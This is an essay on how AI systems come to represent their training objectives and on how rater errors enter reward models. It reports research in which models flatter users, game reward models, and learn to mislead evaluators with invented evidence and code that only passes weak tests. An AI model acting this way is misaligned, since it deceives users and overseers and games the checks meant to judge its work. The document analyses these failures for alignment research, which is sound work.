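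Anchoring also makes content hard to change. Cappelen and Dever discuss a cancer detector that keeps learning after its release and may gradually come to respond to something other than cancer. A strict anchoring theory implies that its output still refers to cancer and is increasingly mistaken. The simple causal theory had the same problem with "Madagascar".

### Whose interests decide which source is dominant?

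Evans's idea of a dominant source allowed reference to change, and Cappelen and Dever apply it to AI systems. In their version, a system can denote the object that is the dominant causal source of its inputs. SmartCredit's output would be about Lucie because she is the main source of the information in her file.

The dominant source can change because new inputs come from somewhere else, or because existing inputs are weighted differently. Suppose Lucie's file has 20 entries, and a clerk starts adding entries about another customer with the same name. One such entry makes no difference. After 60, the other woman is the source of three-quarters of the file, and the output is plausibly about her. The source could also change without further entries. If the clerk has added only ten, but the bank decides to ignore everything older than two years, most of the entries that still count may come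 from the other woman.

Evans's theory left unclear what determines the weight each causal source gets. Cappelen and Dever hold that dominance depends on the interests of the people who interpret the system. They similarly adapt another theory, on which the best interpretation of a speaker is the one on which the speaker knows the most. Because an AI system may not know anything, they look instead for the interpretation that gives the most knowledge to the people who read its outputs.

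The example of the United States and California helps explain why interests might be needed. Suppose a system forecasts house prices, and 90 per cent of its data comes from California and the rest from other states. The United States' share is 100 per cent, because it includes California and the other states, and Earth's share is also 100 per cent. If the largest share made a source dominant, no state could ever be dominant over the country that contains it. An economist who studies national growth might treat the system as representing the United States on the basis of a lopsided sample. A Californian official might treat it as representing California, with some irrelevant data mixed in.

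We can compare the candidates without mentioning anyone's interests by asking where a change in prices would most affect the data. Doubling prices in California would change the data a great deal, while doubling them in Ohio would barely matter, so this test favours California. But the same test might favour the Californian coast over California as a whole, and somebody still has to decide where to draw the boundary. It is reasonable to decide that according to our interests, provided we choose only among real sources of the data, so an interest in French house prices doesn't make this a system about France.

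Interest-relative dominance is less satisfactory for explaining what the system does. If the economist leaves and the official takes over, the referent changes from the United States to California even though nothing in the system has changed. If both use it on the same day, either it has two referents or there must be a rule about whose interests count. Evans's theory had less trouble with this because the people whose interests gave the information its weight were also the people using the name. What mattered to them helped explain what they said, whereas nothing about the economist explains why the system made a particular forecast.

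Cappelen and Dever state their principle for objects, but a learned objective concerns a property. Properties can overlap as California and the United States do. Elsewhere in the book, they contrast a system that detects defaults with one that detects costly defaults. Every costly default is a default, so the two systems would often respond to the same borrowers. A regulator worried about how many people fall into debt and a shareholder worried about losses could interpret the same network differently, and its training history might fit both interpretations equally well.

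### What training selected

Another group of theories, called teleosemantics, uses the training history but leaves the interpreters out. These theories come from work on animals. In a frog's ancestors, a certain kind of brain activity carried information about flies, which helped them feed and reproduce. The same kind of activity in the frog therefore has the function of carrying information about flies, and so it represents flies. In general, these theories explain what a state represents by what its ancestors, or earlier stages of the same state, did that caused them to be kept.

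Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply the idea to large language models. For a state to represent something, they require that it carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and that the system use that information. A representation must also be able to be wrong. For example, brain cells that respond to edges sometimes respond to an optical illusion where there is no edge. Calling this an error requires a standard for what the cells should have done, which a history of selection can supply.

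Training can play the role of natural selection. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of developers who train a chatbot further to make its answers more accurate. An answer's success then depends on how the world is, and training keeps the states that carry information relevant to success. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because this helps it predict the next move.

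Some writers doubt that training history can fix what a text-only system represents. Butlin (2021) argues in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* that language models perform only linguistic tasks and that this limits what they can represent. Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that people write about the world they live in, so text carries indirect information about it, much as books give their readers information about ancient cities. This reply shows that information about the world is available to a model, but not that training selected for it, which depends on what the developers rewarded.

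### What people use the system for

The abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, for a 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, rejects the appeal to history. An AI system is an artefact, and people usually decide what artefacts are for. On this view, a system's deployment function is what people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot deployed to answer factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next word.

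The view has to explain how states inside the network get functions, since no engineer wrote them by hand or knows what most of them do. The abstract answers with a comparison to Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Minerals in the concrete form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know this, but forming plates was still the minerals' function because it contributed to what the Romans wanted. In the same way, the function of a state in a network is whatever it does to help the system with its task. If its function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it misrepresents.

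The main argument for this view is that it fits the aims of interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, usually to explain how well a system performs its current task and where it might fail. They care less about the role a state played in training, which may have been quite different from its current role.

That is true of much of this work, but some failures involve states that serve nobody's purpose. Suppose a chatbot has a state that tracks how likely a user is to check its answer, and the chatbot takes less care when checking is unlikely. Researchers would want to find that state and say what it represents. But the state doesn't help with anything the designers or users want, so it has no deployment function and, on this view, would seem to represent nothing.

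### A detector of good answers

We can apply all these theories to one case. Developers want a network that detects good answers to factual questions, and by "good" they just mean accurate. They ask raters to mark 1,000 answers as good or bad. The raters can't check the facts and take confidence as a sign of expertise, so they mark every confident answer as good and every hesitant one as bad. Real raters would be less consistent, but this simplification makes it easier to see where the theories differ.

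| | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, so marked good | 400 | 100 |
| Hesitant, so marked bad | 100 | 400 |

After training, a state inside the network becomes active whenever an answer sounds confident, and the network then outputs "good". Someone now shows the network a confident answer saying that the Danube flows into the Baltic, when it flows into the Black Sea, and the state becomes active. If the state represents accuracy, it has misrepresented the answer. If it represents confidence, it has represented the answer correctly, but the developers have a detector of the wrong thing.

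The two versions of anchoring give different results here. All 500 answers marked good are confident but only 400 are accurate, so if the property they share fixes the content, the network represents confident answers. But the raters meant "good", and believed that confident answers were more likely to be good. If their meaning fixes the content, the network represents good answers and is wrong about the Danube. This assumes that the raters and developers meant the same thing by "good". If some raters valued confidence for its own sake, they applied a different standard, and no single meaning could fix the content.

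Applying the dominant-source principle here requires extending it from objects to properties. Confidence matches all 1,000 labels and accuracy matches 800, so confidence is dominant on a simple count. However, the developers are interested in accuracy, and may say that the raters' habit is noise in a signal that is mostly about accuracy. If their interests settle what is dominant, the network represents accuracy and has made a mistake. This result is uncomfortable because it makes what the network represents depend so much on what the developers wanted it to detect.

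The selection-history view gives less weight to the developers' wishes. The frog's ancestors responded to small dark moving things, but this helped them only when those things were flies. Accuracy played no such role in the network's training. Responding to confidence earned the right score on the 100 confident answers that were inaccurate just as it did on the 400 that were accurate. On the 200 answers where confidence and accuracy differed, training pushed the network away from accuracy every time. Butlin's point about linguistic tasks supports the same conclusion, because a network can detect confidence from an answer's wording, while accuracy depends on the world outside the text.

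The comparison with the frog also suggests a less obvious possibility, that the state might represent what the raters would approve of. Responding to dark specks helped the frog because they were flies, and responding to confidence helped the network because the raters approved of it. If the state became active for a confident but rude answer that the raters would have rejected, it would be wrong if it represents approval but right if it represents confidence. No such answer appeared in training, so it is hard to see how the training history could determine which of the two the state represents.

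Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* describes a general form of this problem. Theories that ground content in an agent's evolutionary or learning history have difficulty giving states definite contents while leaving room for misrepresentation. The more closely we match the content to what training rewarded, the fewer errors the system can have made in training. If we allow a looser match, accuracy is again a candidate for the content, since it fits 80 per cent of the labels.

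Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about accurate answers therefore depends on how developers measure accuracy. It works if someone checks the facts, but these raters didn't. The developers could add a second stage of selection by training ten networks and releasing the one that does best on answers they have checked. Accuracy would then help to explain why they released that network, but if all ten had a state that responds to confidence, it wouldn't explain why the released network has one.

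On the deployment-function view, the system's output about the Danube is a failure, because the developers use the system to detect accurate answers. It is less clear that the system's internal state has failed. The minerals in Roman concrete had the function of forming plates because that was how they helped the concrete last. Similarly, the state helps detect accurate answers by responding to confidence, which coincides with accuracy 80 per cent of the time. Its function would then be to carry information about confidence, which it has done. A defender of the view could instead say that the state contributes by carrying information about accuracy, in which case it has misrepresented the answer. The definition seems to allow both descriptions.

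| Account | What the network represents | The Danube answer |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring by shared property | Confidence | Correct |
| Anchoring by labeller's meaning | Accuracy | Misrepresented |
| Dominant source, on a simple count | Confidence | Correct |
| Dominant source, by the developers' interests | Accuracy | Misrepresented |
| Selection history | Confidence or the raters' approval | Correct |
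| Deployment function | Accuracy for the output, arguably confidence for the state | Output wrong, state arguably right |

Even "confidence" may be too simple a label, because a real network might respond to some mixture of length, tone and vocabulary that has no name. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model may track features that matter for reward without dividing up the world as people do. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever similarly imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records for the cause of falling lifespans. The factor it finds might not correspond to any human category.

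Cappelen and Dever also propose choosing between theories of content by asking what we need contents for. A person reading "good" on a screen needs to know what to conclude about the answer, and the developers' purpose is relevant to that, as it is for the label on any instrument. To find out whether training has given a system a different target from the one its designers intended, we need a theory that allows the system's content to differ from what they intended. The selection-history view suits that question better, even though it may not give a single answer.

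### What the verdict doesn't predict

Suppose a second laboratory is studying writing style and asks raters to mark confident answers. By coincidence, it uses the same 1,000 answers, gets the same labels and ends up with a network identical to the first. If what the labeller meant determines what a network represents, the first network misrepresents the answer about the Danube and the second represents it correctly. But the two networks will give the same output for every answer, so knowing that one of them misrepresents an answer doesn't help predict what either will do.

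The selection history is more useful for prediction, because it includes which features earned a good score. But it can't distinguish features that always occurred together. If every confident answer in training was also free of spelling mistakes, two networks trained on those answers could behave identically until they are shown a confident answer full of misspellings, when one marks it as good and the other marks it as bad. They could also respond differently to correction. Suppose the developers checked the facts and changed the labels on the 200 answers where confidence and accuracy didn't match. A network that already had another state carrying information about accuracy might need only a few examples to start using it, while a network without one would have to learn to recognise accurate answers from the beginning.

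## Does training on a mixed signal favour its largest source?

Raters who mark every confident answer as good are an extreme case. Most ratings probably reflect both accuracy and error. If learned objectives worked like names in Evans's theory, a system trained on such ratings would acquire an objective about whichever of the two contributed more to them. A simple model of ratings shows when this would happen.

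For each answer, let

rating = T + qB + noise.

Suppose a rating is T + qB + noise, where T is how well the answer meets the intended target, B is a feature that raters reward by mistake, such as length, and q is the weight they give B. The noise is made up of random slips that average zero. Suppose also that T and B each have mean 0 and variance 1, that q is 0.3, and, for now, that T and B are independent. Apart from noise, T then accounts for 1/(1 + q²) = 1/1.09, or about 92 per cent, of the variation in ratings, and B accounts for the other 8 per cent.

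### A flexible learner keeps the whole mixture

Suppose a network learns to predict ratings, and training minimises its squared error. If its prediction for some answer is f, the expected squared error for that answer is

(T + qB − f)² + the variance of the noise.

The noise term doesn't depend on f, so the best prediction is f = T + qB. With ample data, a network flexible enough to represent this function will learn the whole mixture, not just its largest part. For example, raters give an average score of 1.6 to a good answer (T = 1) that is also very long (B = 2). A network that had learned only T would predict 1, and further training would move its prediction toward 1.6. More data therefore makes the network reproduce the raters' error more exactly.

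In Evans's theory, by contrast, once the hermit is the dominant source, "Turnip" refers to him alone, and the youth doesn't keep a 40 per cent share of the name. A trained network relies on one source alone only if something limits the network. For example, if it could use just one of the two features, leaving out B would add q² = 0.09 to its average squared error and leaving out T would add 1, so training would keep T.

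The model also applies to comparisons between two answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conditions under which comparisons reveal the difference between two answers' rewards. In this model, that is the difference in T plus q times the difference in B. One condition is that nothing hidden affects both which answers people see and which they prefer. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. The weight q then differs between groups of raters. A network trained on numerical ratings would learn the average q of whoever asks each kind of question, so it would reward jargon most on medical topics.

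### When the target and the error coincide

Now suppose T and B always have the same value in training, because better answers are always longer by a matching amount. The average rating then equals 1.3T, 1.3B and 0.5T + 0.8B. Any mixture whose two weights add to 1.3 fits the ratings equally well. As with the confident answers that never had spelling mistakes, we can't use the training data to tell the two features apart.

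Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that strongly correlated features take far more data to separate, even when the correlation is imperfect. They give the example of completeness and brevity, which seldom occur together. If one answer in a hundred were long and inaccurate or short and accurate, only those answers would help to separate length from accuracy.

The weights the network learns then depend on the learning process. For example, a linear model might represent T internally with strength 1 and B with strength 3, perhaps because length is much easier to read off a text than accuracy. Its prediction is uT + 3vB, and u and v both start at zero. Because T and B are equal in training, each step changes v three times as much as u, so v is always 3u and the weight on B is 9u. Training stops changing u and v when the weights on T and B add up to 1.3, which gives 0.13T + 1.17B. The network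 therefore gives the error nine times as much weight as the target, even though the raters gave the target more than three times as much weight as the error.

Real networks show a similar bias even when features don't coincide. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the right label and how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. Deep networks relied on available features more than was statistically optimal, and sometimes favoured them over more predictive ones. So although an ideal learner with unlimited data would recover T + qB, a real one may give the easier feature too much weight.

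A feature's availability depends on the training data and the model's size, as well as on the feature itself. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found in experiments that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller language models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length.

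### Selecting high scores

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a system writes n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning has a broadly similar effect.

Suppose the reward model has learned the mixture perfectly, so an answer's score is S = T + 0.3B, and suppose that T and B are independent and normally distributed. The variance of S is 1.09, and the covariance of T with S is 1. For normal variables, the expected value of T given a score s is the covariance divided by the variance, times s:

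E[T | S = s] = s/1.09 ≈ 0.92s.

The rater error supplies the remaining 0.08s. This is less than its share of the total weight, which is 0.3/1.3, or 23 per cent, because the weight q enters twice. When q is small, B has little influence on which answers get high scores, and whatever B those answers have adds little to the score.

The best of 100 answers has an expected score of about 2.62, of which 2.40 comes from T. Selecting directly on T would have given 2.51, so the error lowers T by about 4 per cent. T keeps rising however large n becomes. Under these assumptions, the source with the largest share of the training variation also contributes the largest share of the selected answers' scores, and the two shares are equal.

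Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a general version of this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They point out that true quality could never fall as the score rose if independent, normally distributed error were the only problem, but it did fall in their experiments.

### When errors can be extreme

The picture changes if B is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but much less rare than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give conditions under which extreme selection achieves nothing. Write X for qB, the part of the score that comes from the error. The conditions are:

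1. T and X are independent, and T has a finite mean.
2. X is subexponential. For very large x, the sum of two independent draws of X is about twice as likely to exceed x as a single draw is. A huge total therefore nearly always comes from one huge draw, not from two fairly large ones.
3. T has a much lighter tail than X. For some p greater than 1, the quantity tᵖ × P(T > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

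Then E[T | T + X ≥ t] approaches the plain average of T as the threshold t rises. The selected answers have very high scores but are no better than answers picked at random. The conditions do not require q to be large.

For an example of this, suppose T is normal and q is 0.3, as before, but B has a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a variance of 1). The error still makes up only 8 per cent of the variation in the scores.

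| Score of the answer | Expected T if B is normal | Expected T if B is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.4 |

The two cases are hard to tell apart up to a score of about 3, but they are very different by 10. The error alone exceeds 10 about once in 175,000 answers, while T exceeds 10 about once in 10²³, so an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary answer with an extremely large error.

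Developers often try to prevent such results by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model. They usually measure this by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two give to each answer. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If a policy gives a total probability of c/t to answers with errors above t, its average score rises by roughly c. As t grows, the gain stays about the same, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, show that limiting Rényi divergence, which is more sensitive to large increases in the probability of rare answers, puts a finite bound on the expected reward. This bound prevents the worst exploitation of errors but doesn't guarantee that T improves.

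Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but found nothing that a policy could easily exploit. This is indirect evidence about whether the models' errors are heavy-tailed, since the researchers measured scores rather than errors.

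Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good selection if they depend on the target. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies answers whose true quality has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, selection approaches that limit, while heavy-tailed errors bring quality back to the average. But if the errors are normal and vary most among the worst answers, selection can do worse than random choice, because bad answers get most of the extreme scores. This happened in one simulation. Quality also declined in another, even though the score's rank accuracy was 0.83, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

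*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) likewise drops the assumption of independence. In one of its cases, optimising the measure drives the real goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which answers the errors affect as well as how extreme the errors get.

### Reward-model overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when a system's score keeps rising but its true quality falls. To measure it without paying for huge numbers of human ratings, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the comparisons for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, using best-of-n selection or reinforcement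 learning, and checked the results with the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy. The gold score followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-n case, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly.

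One question in the study is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, its top answer was about a tornado. The proxy scored this much higher than the sponge, but the gold model scored it below zero. Individual questions don't follow the curve neatly, however. The proxy's top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge.

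These experiments contain no rater error in the sense of qB, because whatever the gold model prefers counts as correct. The errors arise because the proxy learns the gold model imperfectly. Gao and colleagues say their setting leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want. More data reduces the proxy's learning errors but not that mismatch.

Gao and colleagues suspect that the gold score falls because optimisation produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy will keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors depend on the quality of the answers, since the reward models they tested seemed light-tailed. They allow that the 2022 models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors.

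Later work has found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on rubrics (lists of marking criteria). On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. The direct-alignment study of 2024 found a similar curve for methods that don't train a separate reward model.

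Stronger selection doesn't always lower true quality, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount is inaccurate but still ranks the answers correctly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

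Gui and colleagues measured how often choosing high-scoring answers lowers accuracy, checking the answers for correctness instead of relying on a gold model. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at the best of 2 answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower at the best of 32. With a Starling model, any selection reduced accuracy, which fell by 16.5 points. Kwa and colleagues had tested a Starling model of about the same size, and its scores appeared light-tailed, which suggests that light-tailed scores are little reassurance.

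Findings on school mathematics problems conflict. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on the GSM8K benchmark rose and then fell under several reward models, whereas Gui and colleagues found no statistically supported fall with four reward models and up to 256 answers. Even a curve that is still rising may fall under stronger selection. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, moderately heavy-tailed errors produced no decline up to the best of 512, although the theory implies that one must eventually occur.

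More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

Allowing more divergence than about log M therefore doesn't help without more data. The proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. This 500-fold increase in data raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The formula fitted the peak gold scores very well, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy.

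Developers can also collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds. Overoptimisation shrank, but the gains diminished after the third round and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Their labels came from a gold model. If raters had rewarded length, each round would have trained the new reward model to reward it too.

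*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) extends the worry to much more capable systems. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable results. The proof assumes that optimising an arbitrary objective would leave the world far worse than doing nothing, which is plausible for a very powerful agent but not for a chatbot picking the best of 32 answers.

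### Three meanings of "dominant"

The dominant source of a training signal could be the source of most of the variation in the ratings, the feature that is easiest to learn, or the feature that most influences which answers optimisation favours. These can be three different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters reward accuracy with a weight of 1 and length with a weight of 0.3, as before. One answer in 10,000 also contains a convincing fabricated reference, which raters mistake for strong evidence and reward with 20 extra points. Length is the easiest feature to learn, but with enough data the reward model learns all three. Developers then keep the answer it scores highest out of 100,000.

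| Source | Share of variation in training | Easiest to learn? | Share of the winning answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88% | No | 7% |
| Length | 8% | Yes | Under 1% |
| Fabricated reference | 4% | No | 93% |

Accuracy dominates the training data. If training stopped early, length might dominate what the network had learned. Fabricated references dominate the final selection, because about ten of the 100,000 answers contain one and those answers outscore all the others. The selected answer has an expected accuracy of about 1.4. The highest-scoring of only 100 answers would usually contain no fabricated reference, and its expected accuracy would be about 2.4.

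None of these meanings is clearly the closest to Evans's. He rejected simple counting because some information matters more to a name's users, which counts against relying only on the share of variation. But ease of learning doesn't measure importance either, and the third meaning makes the dominant source depend on how hard the developers optimise. If they pick the best of 100,000 answers instead of the best of 100, the dominant source changes from accuracy to fabricated references, even though the ratings and the reward model stay the same.

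## Do models trained on human ratings learn the raters' errors?

A trained model may show a rater error for at least three reasons. The error may account for most of what the ratings reward. It may be a small part of the ratings that the reward model exaggerates or that optimisation amplifies, like the fabricated references in the invented example. Or the model may have had the fault before anyone rated its answers, and training failed to remove it. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure the ratings, the reward model, and the system before and after training. Few of the best-known experiments include all of these measurements.

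### The robot hand

The example of the claw that only seemed to grasp a ball comes from early work on learning from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's choices between short clips of the agents' behaviour. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement, although people judged only about 0.1 per cent of what the agents did. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* adds that human feedback sometimes worked better than the environment's own reward. Ratings can therefore teach an intended target quite well.

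In the grasping task, the look of a grasp was the dominant source of the ratings, because the evaluators had trouble judging depth and had no other evidence. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The robot learned something different once the raters could see these lines, so the error probably came from the ratings.

### Longer answers

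Language models often write longer answers after training on ratings. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets and sorted the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one). They then compared rewards before and after training within each band, where any gain couldn't be due to length.

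They also trained models with a reward that depended only on length. Simulated raters, built from OpenAI's models, compared these models' answers with answers from the model before reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Average length in tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
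| WebGPT | Human raters | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a technical forum | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | A model prompted to write better and worse answers | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the gain in reward came from longer answers. The human raters had favoured these only slightly, but the reward model exaggerated the preference, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When the researchers balanced the data to remove the advantage of longer answers, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length. This fits the finding that networks rely too heavily on features that are easy to extract.

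No human chose between the answers in RLCD, yet its reward model still favoured length, even after balancing, so rater error can't explain every case of length bias. Favouring length isn't always an error either, since a longer answer may be more informative. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer texts than training on the length-only reward did, but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Training for length must have improved the answers in some other way too, at least as the simulated raters judged them.

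Developers have since tried to remove the bias toward long answers, and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. They compared each wrong answer with two correct ones, one of similar length and one more than twice as long. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

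### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy here means putting agreement with the user ahead of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it. When the user questioned a correct answer, they often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

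To test whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with the others held fixed. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the estimated chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful answers also had an advantage.

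Matching a user's beliefs is an error only when those beliefs are false. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three datasets. They took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which raters preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The difference was often largest when the user was right.

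When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, however, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Unwarranted agreement thus seems to be a minor source of these ratings overall but a substantial one in some conversations, depending on who does the rating.

### How a small preference grows

Even a weak preference for agreement can have a large effect under strong optimisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the effect for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's false claim with probability p. After training, the probability is

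pm₁ / (pm₁ + (1 − p)m₀),

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the original model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over its other answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every answer that corrects the user, and the model originally agrees 20 per cent of the time. Training raises this to 29 per cent with β = 1, and to 65 per cent with the stronger optimisation of β = 4. If the model had originally agreed only once in 1,000 times, the rate would still be below 1 per cent after training with β = 4. Amplification therefore depends on how often the model agreed before training as well as on the ratings. If agreeing answers instead scored 0.5 lower, training with β = 4 would reduce agreement from 20 to 3 per cent.

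Selecting answers with a reward model can make sycophancy more or less common. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of questions in which the user expressed a false belief. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, sycophancy became more common as n increased in best-of-n selection, while on the rest it became less common. The model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

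The researchers also suggest that people who rate answers to their own questions may reward sycophancy more, because they share the misconception in the question. The large preference for agreement with false moral claims in the Chatbot Arena data fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback and repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, sycophantic answers to factual questions and repeated mistakes both became less common. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and remained so afterwards, so its earlier training on text and example answers probably contributed.

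### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can't penalise mistakes they don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings makes mistakes harder to notice. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, while another wrote programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program.

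They used two reward models for the questions, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was passing the benchmark's two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
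|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The question-answering model invented evidence even before training, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing. One program passed all the tests that people wrote for it, but only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The misleading behaviour therefore depended on the faulty reward and wasn't just a result of further training.

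It is less clear whether ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to faults in the experiment. The reward models for the question-answering task didn't receive the passage, so they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which in about 87 per cent of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had almost no way to earn more reward except by sounding convincing.

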